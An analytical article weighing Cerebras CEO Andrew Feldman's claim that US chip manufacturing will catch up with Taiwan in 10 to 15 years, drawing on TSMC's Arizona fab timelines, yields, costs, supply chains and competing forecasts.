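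The US gap has been easiest to see in advanced packaging, the step that joins finished silicon to memory, power and other chips. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the Arizona plant's first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. TSMC did the advanced packaging for those chips in Taiwan, so the wafer had to go there before it could become a working product. It added to American output of advanced chips, but an American customer couldn't have used it if Taiwan had been cut off.

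Feldman's remarks on Odd Lots best fit the meanings of catching up that concern process technology and a complete supply chain. He wanted American fabs to work at the cutting edge now and in ten years, with an industry around them. He gave no target share of world output and mentioned the cost of fabs only to explain why they are hard to build.

### Where a Cerebras processor comes from

Cerebras's own product shows how little a single national measure can reveal about a particular chip.

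| Step | Who does it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Cerebras | United States |
| Wafer, including its memory | TSMC, on a 5-nanometre process | Taiwan |
| Packaging, assembly and testing | Cerebras and contract manufacturers | United States and other countries |
| Servers, switches, cooling units and other parts | Outside suppliers | Several countries |
| Operation in Cerebras's cloud | Cerebras, in leased data centres | United States and Canada |

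A lithography machine can expose only a small area at a time, so TSMC prints the wafer in 84 separate sections, according to *Cerebras Couldn't Exist Without TSMC*, a post by the investment firm Good AI. Instead of cutting the sections apart as it normally would, TSMC adds more than a million wires across the gaps between them, so all 84 work as one processor.

The packaging is also unusual. Good AI describes a custom frame that feeds 23 kilowatts straight into the face of the wafer while water cools the back. Silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they heat up, which could crack such a large wafer, so Cerebras developed a material to go between them. Cerebras says in its prospectus that it does some of the packaging, assembly and testing itself and leaves the rest to contractors, some of them outside the US.

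Cerebras's processor doesn't need the newest kind of fab. It uses a 5-nanometre process, two generations behind the one TSMC introduced in Taiwan in 2025, and TSMC's 4-nanometre process in Arizona is a refinement of the 5-nanometre one. The processor also doesn't need CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method that mounts a graphics processor beside its memory. Nvidia's Arizona wafers went back to Taiwan for packaging, but Cerebras's wouldn't necessarily have to. If TSMC made Cerebras's wafers in Arizona, the company could have a largely American supply chain from design to data centre, even if US chip manufacturing as a whole remained well behind Taiwan's.

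Moving production would still take work. Cerebras designs most of its products for a specific process, typically at one fab, and warns that changing foundries would require new proprietary processes, which could be expensive and slow production. Good AI claims that the manufacturing method wouldn't transfer to Samsung or Intel at all. That is probably too strong, and Good AI has a stake in the argument because it promotes close foundry partnerships as an investment theme. TSMC's Arizona plant is clearly the easier option, because TSMC already knows how to make the wafer. But a lot depends on whether TSMC would give scarce American capacity to a fairly small customer with unusual requirements.

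### Supply without a guarantee

Cerebras depends on TSMC for all its wafers but has no formal long-term agreement that guarantees them. It buys nearly all its components and manufacturing services through individual purchase orders, and often negotiates the price for each order. TSMC could cut or stop deliveries at short notice, or charge more. TSMC also makes chips for Cerebras's competitors, some of which buy far more wafers and may have long-term commitments that TSMC would meet first when supply is short.

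Cerebras's promises to its customers are much firmer than its rights to the wafers it needs to keep them. OpenAI can cancel if Cerebras misses its delivery deadlines, but Cerebras has no guaranteed supply of wafers. An earthquake or a war might legally excuse a supplier from delivering without excusing Cerebras. Because wafers have long lead times, Cerebras also has to order them well before it knows exactly how many it will need, and a varying share of each order goes to waste.

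Feldman was more relaxed about wafer supply in interviews. He told Odd Lots that TSMC had "given us as many wafers as we've needed" and that data centres were the real constraint and would remain so for at least the next 15 to 18 months. One reason Cerebras can get enough wafers is that TSMC doesn't make its chips at the 3-nanometre fab, which he described as the one under most pressure. If Cerebras moves from its older process to a newer one to keep ahead of Nvidia, it will lose that advantage and have to compete with Nvidia for the same fabs.

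He also told 20VC that memory was the second-tightest part of the AI supply chain, after space in TSMC's fabs, according to Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026). Both statements can be true if the industry is short of fab space in general but Cerebras has enough for now. The eight- to tenfold expansion that SiliconANGLE reports will test whether that remains true, because it requires a similar increase in wafers.

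The IPO money could help Cerebras get a firmer commitment from TSMC by letting it pay in advance for capacity or place orders it can't cancel. But no contract would protect it from losing access to Taiwan, which China claims and hasn't ruled out taking by force. Cerebras lists military conflict, earthquakes, typhoons and water shortages among the events that could interrupt its supply, and notes that many of its suppliers are in places of high geopolitical tension, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

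Nvidia and AMD also depend on TSMC, so a complete shutdown would hurt Cerebras's main rivals as well. A partial shutdown could do more harm to Cerebras's competitive position, because TSMC would have to ration its output and Cerebras has neither a guaranteed allocation nor the bargaining power of a large customer.

### What leaving out separate memory changes

Most AI processors sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model and feed data to the processor. Only Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the US make HBM. Feldman told 20VC that prices had in some cases risen fourfold or fivefold, and that he expected shortages to last at least several more years. He said memory makers can add capacity only by building a whole new fab, which he estimated would cost $40 billion and take five years.

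Cerebras avoids HBM by using SRAM, a faster type of memory that TSMC builds into the wafer alongside the computing circuits. Cerebras therefore doesn't have to compete for HBM or pay its price. But the design shifts memory work from fabs in other countries to TSMC, which makes the computing circuits for Nvidia's processors but not their main memory.

It also uses a lot of silicon, because SRAM takes up much more room than ordinary memory for the same amount of data. The current wafer holds 44 gigabytes. Feldman said Cerebras runs Kimi K2, an open-source model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte per parameter, the model fills 1,000 gigabytes, so keeping all of it in SRAM takes 23 wafers. Cerebras has to get all 23 from TSMC before it can serve the model to anyone, though one set can then serve many users.

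Cerebras hasn't entirely escaped the memory shortage either. The service it is preparing with AWS will split the work between Cerebras systems and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do use HBM. Cerebras also buys servers, whose ordinary memory chips come largely from the same three manufacturers.

With a design like this, the US would need fewer industries for a complete domestic supply chain. Americans could run AI models on it without HBM or the packaging lines that attach it to processors. But they would need more wafers from advanced foundries, the part of the supply chain where the US depends most on Taiwan.

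## Whether 10 to 15 years is a sound estimate

Feldman gave no calculation for his estimate of 10 to 15 years, but his interviews that month contain most of an argument for it. He said that the US lost its suppliers along with its fabs and that a new fab takes five or six years to build. According to Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview 20VC published on 26 May 2026, he also blamed slow construction on local rules and inconsistent American policy, and called progress on US fabs far from sufficient.

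These points don't add up to 10 to 15 years. The argument needs at least four more premises, which Feldman may hold but didn't state:

- Skilled workers left along with the fabs, so a new fab takes extra time to reach a good yield, the percentage of its chips that work.
- Suppliers come back only after fabs are buying in volume.
- Fabs have to be built one after another.
- Taiwan doesn't get further ahead in the meantime.

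### Building times in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the best test, because the same company builds similar fabs in Taiwan. This was the schedule in early December 2026:

| Plant | Construction began | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 2021 | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 2022 | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third fab | April 2025 | 2 nm and A16 | By the end of the decade (target) |
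| Fourth fab | 2026 | 2 nm and A16 | No date |
| Fifth fab | December 2026 | Not announced | No date |
| First packaging plant | 2026 | | No date |

A16 is a refinement of the 2-nanometre generation. TSMC also plans to bring the next generation, A14, to Phoenix, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC has not announced a date.

Both early fabs had delays. TSMC (2022) expected 4-nanometre production in 2024 and 3-nanometre production in 2026. In 2023 it delayed the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, but production started in late 2024 after all. Orion's *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* reports that the second fab slipped to 2028 before TSMC brought it forward to 2027. TSMC gave the third-quarter target on its October 2026 results call, which Zhang covers in *台积电法说会*.

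Feldman's estimate of five or six years is a little long. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction, or four and a half from the announcement. The second will have taken nearly five. The third could be quicker. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into it in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Qualifying a production line and bringing it up to speed can take up to a year after that (TrendForce, 2025, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*). On that schedule, production would start by autumn 2028, about three and a half years after the ground-breaking.

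Taiwan still looks much faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Work may have begun before the announcement, however.

The bigger problem for the estimate is that a company can build several fabs at once. In Arizona, TSMC has one fab running, is equipping a second and has started on three more. Five overlapping projects can add output much faster than two or three built one after another. Only the process generations have to come in order, and a company can work on the next one while it is still building the last fab.

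### Yield and skills

The first Arizona fab quickly reached a good yield. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona, Rick Cassidy, said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. They point out that the comparison is skewed in Arizona's favour, because TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan and Arizona began mostly with small chips of around 100 square millimetres. A random defect is much less likely to hit a chip that size than one of Nvidia's chips, which measure almost 800 square millimetres.

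So a lack of American experience didn't add years to the yield ramp. But TSMC had brought in much of the experience, including its long-standing construction partners from Taiwan. This may not work for a dozen plants, because TSMC also needs those people in Taiwan.

TSMC's first American venture went much worse. In 1996 it set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, with three of its customers. Costs overran almost everywhere, operations took four years to stabilize, and the profit margin on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent below Taiwan's. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later called it a dream that became a nightmare. TSMC's results in Arizona suggest that it learned from this, at least about running a fab.

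### Cost

Chips cost more to make in Arizona, but TSMC and its customers can evidently bear the expense. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points in the first years and 3 to 4 points later, according to a call transcript from AllMind. The effect on the overseas fabs' own margin could be much larger. If, for illustration, they brought in a tenth of revenue, a company-wide loss of 2.5 points would mean their margin was 25 points lower than elsewhere.

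TSMC's company-wide margin was still 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports that C.C. Wei, the chief executive, also said in October that prices vary by place of production. Production could stay more expensive in the US than in Taiwan for decades without stopping TSMC from building there.

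### Suppliers and packaging

Feldman's case is stronger on suppliers. TSMC's co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou says the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had yet to set up in Arizona.

TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on the industrial gas company Linde. An outage at Linde's facility that year sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers. TSMC's American subsidiary earned US$1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, 99 percent less than in the quarter before, according to Taiwan News. Rising costs at the second fab may also have lowered earnings. By July 2026 the first fab was again contributing to profits, according to Chen.

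It is less clear whether suppliers come only after volume exists. Linde came early, presumably because a fab can't start without gas. Chemical makers can ship from Asia, so they have more reason to wait. A January 2026 US–Taiwan trade deal is meant to shorten the wait. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the deal includes $250 billion of Taiwanese investment to bring more of the supply chain to the US, on top of $250 billion from Taiwanese companies for chipmaking and other industries.

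The claim that the suppliers left is also too broad. TSMC named six long-time toolmakers at its Arizona equipment ceremony in 2022, and three of them, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, are American. The US kept much of its toolmaking while losing ground in contract manufacturing, chemicals and packaging.

TSMC hasn't said which chips its first Arizona packaging plant will handle or when. Meanwhile, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the company is turning the small Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

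### Rules, policy and customers

Permits do add time. Patel and colleagues estimate that they take about twice as long to get in the US as in Taiwan, which sets deadlines for some decisions. In spring 2025, Wei made the start of the third and fourth fabs conditional on permits, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC began the third within hours of getting its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

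But permits don't explain most of the second fab's timetable. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and didn't plan to move equipment in until the second half of 2026, at least half a year later. Starting production would take up to another year after that.

The evidence on inconsistent policy is weaker still. Policy swings didn't put off TSMC, which raised its Arizona commitment from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in 2026, through two changes of president and a shift in emphasis from subsidies to tariffs. They may have put off smaller suppliers, which have less bargaining power in Washington.

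Intel's and Samsung's projects suggest that a lack of customers can also delay a fab, which Feldman's argument leaves out. Intel began its newest Arizona fab in September 2021 and had it in production about four years later. In January 2022 it announced another site in Ohio, where production was due to start in 2025, but it has since postponed the start to 2030 or 2031. Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 for production in 2024, then delayed it to 2026 while it looked for customers. Its major order, $16.5 billion from Tesla, came only in July 2025.

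All three projects faced American rules. The difference was mostly money and demand. Intel had its own processors to make in Arizona, but in Ohio it was short of both cash and outside customers. Without buyers, a fab can take ten years even if the permits come quickly.

### Taiwan as a moving target

A fixed number of years makes sense only if the target isn't moving or the US is gaining on it. The gap hasn't yet narrowed for TSMC's own processes.

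| Process | Taiwan | Arizona | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2–3 years |
| 3 nm | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | More than 4½ years |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | 2028–2030 (expected) | 3–5 years |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | Unknown |

A new process generation arrives in Taiwan about every three years. Suppose Arizona gets the 2-nanometre process three and a half years late, and the delay then shrinks by the same amount with each generation. Arizona would catch up around 2036 if the delay shrinks by a year each time, around 2041 if it shrinks by eight months, and not until the late 2040s if it shrinks by six months. Counted from May 2026, Feldman's range runs from 2036 to 2041, so it fits a delay that shrinks by 8 to 12 months per generation. That is possible, but the record so far shows no such trend. If the delay stays at three years, the US never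 catches up this way, however many fabs it has.

Taiwan also has reasons to keep the gap. In late 2025 its officials described a rule under which TSMC may take abroad only technology at least two generations behind its best at home. If the government enforces it, the US cannot legally catch up through TSMC's newest process. Intel offers another route because it develops its processes in the US. Its 18A yields have reportedly risen from 65 percent to as high as 85 percent, according to a July 2026 TrendForce report, but it still has to win large outside customers.

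The US can still gain share of output while staying a generation behind. TSMC plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so Taiwan's output will keep growing too. Once TSMC completes its announced projects, Arizona should have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix, as cited by TrendForce.

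TSMC hasn't said when it will finish its Arizona plan, but its budget allows a rough estimate. It planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026, and analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected about $75 billion in 2027. If Arizona got 30 percent of that spending, the full $265 billion would take about 14 years at the 2026 rate and 12 at the 2027 rate. Whatever TSMC has already spent would shorten those times. So 10 to 15 years is a sensible estimate for finishing the plan, which would still leave most of TSMC's advanced capacity in Taiwan.

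### Other forecasts

Several people who know the industry have made similar forecasts, though they often meant different things by catching up. In November 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the US was 10 to 20 years from supply-chain independence. That would be between 2033 and 2043, which includes Feldman's whole range. But independence is a harder target than matching Taiwan, because Taiwan's own supply chain isn't independent.

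Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, measures success by "how many wafers are being built in America". In January 2026 he said that chipmaking had taken decades to settle in Asia and wouldn't come back quickly, according to Fox Business' *Former Intel CEO warns US chip comeback still has long way*. His remarks fit Feldman's estimate, but Gelsinger gave no number, so they would fit almost any forecast of a slow return.

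Two forecasts of output are more precise. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected that the US would have 28 percent of world capacity for processors below 10 nanometres by 2032. In January 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected Taiwan and the US to split production of chips of 5 nanometres and below 85 to 15 in 2030 and 80 to 20 in 2036. The American projection fits Feldman's estimate if catching up means reaching a large minority share. If catching up means anything near parity, Kung's forecast doesn't fit, because Taiwan would still make four times as much as the US in 2036, when Feldman's range begins.

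US officials are more optimistic. According to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the ground-breaking on 4 December 2026 that US fabs supplied less than 2 percent of Americans' cutting-edge chips when Trump took office, and that this was heading for 40 and then 50 percent. He gave no date, and his forecast contradicts Feldman's only if he meant within a few years. North American customers bring in about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, so 30 percent of its newest capacity could cover 40 percent of what they buy, which makes Lutnick's 40 percent more plausible. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called moving 40 percent of the island's chip capacity to the US impossible, but Lutnick's figure is a share of the chips Americans buy.

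Morris Chang disagreed with all of them in 2022. He expected American production to grow somewhat but to stay too expensive to compete, and called the subsidies "a very expensive exercise in futility". If catching up means matching costs, he thought it wouldn't happen. The Arizona yields weaken his case somewhat, though the lower overseas margins support it.

### A 20-year exemption from local rules

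Feldman proposes exempting TSMC's US plants from local ordinances for 20 years and letting the company build to the same standards as in Taiwan. The length makes sense because a fab takes four or five years to build and runs for much longer. A promise lasting through several governments would also address his complaint about inconsistent policy, if later governments kept it. The exemption would help most with permits, where the US is clearly slower.

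Still, the exemption seems too broad for the problem. It would do nothing about the year needed to install and qualify equipment, the missing chemical plants or the shortage of customers for Intel and Samsung. Feldman describes it as covering local rules, so federal reviews would remain. The exemption would also favour one foreign company over American competitors unless they got the same terms.

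Local rules protect things that neighbours care about, such as water in a desert city. On its Arizona page, TSMC promises to comply fully with local environmental protections and plans a plant, due in 2028, that would let it recycle at least 90 percent of its water. An exemption that let the company skip such measures could turn residents against the next fab. Feldman's advice on data centres is better than his proposal for fabs. He told 20VC that data-centre builders can win over most communities by being open with them and paying for the infrastructure they need.

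An exemption also wouldn't provide the roads and other infrastructure that new plants need. In Japan, workers arriving for TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto overloaded the local infrastructure, including roads, and construction of the second plant missed its expected start in early 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports. Copying Taiwan's deadlines for permit decisions would be a more modest fix that would remove much of the waiting while leaving the standards in place.

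### Feldman's expertise and interests

Feldman has spent ten years getting TSMC to make a processor that no one had made before, so he knows a lot about lead times, packaging and how hard it is to move a design between fabs. But he hasn't built or run a fab, and TSMC's managers know far more than he does about construction and supplier contracts, although they have to please both Washington and Taipei.

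Feldman had reasons both to overstate the estimate and to understate it. Cerebras depends on TSMC for its planned expansion, so cheaper and faster TSMC fabs would help it directly, and a long estimate makes the case for government help sound more urgent. But telling investors on the day of an IPO that the US will depend on Taiwan for another decade draws attention to one of the company's main risks, so he is less likely to have exaggerated to promote the stock.

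### Results that would test the estimate

Feldman's range begins in 2036, so results up to 2035 can show whether the US is on course for it but can't prove it right. The process figures below come from the shrinking delay worked out above, and the output figures are based on the assumption that catching up means a large minority share.

| By the end of | Measure | Estimate too long | Estimate plausible | Estimate too short |
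|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | A14 in Arizona | In volume production | Production due in 2031 | No fab ready for the equipment |
| 2030 | Packaging of AI chips made in Arizona | Mostly in the US | Partly in the US | Nearly all in Taiwan |
| 2035 | Delay behind Taiwan on TSMC's newest process | None | About a year | Three years or more |
| 2035 | US share of leading-edge output | 40% or more | 25–35% | Under 20% |

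The results could easily conflict. In 2035, the US might make 30 percent of the world's leading-edge chips while Arizona's process technology is still three years behind Taiwan's. That would fit Feldman's estimate if it is judged by output, but count against it if it is judged by process technology.

Intel could also make the TSMC comparison much less important. If by 2030 it were making its newest chips in the US in large volumes for Nvidia or AMD, at prices and yields close to TSMC's, American customers would have a domestic source of leading-edge chips at least six years before Feldman's range begins.
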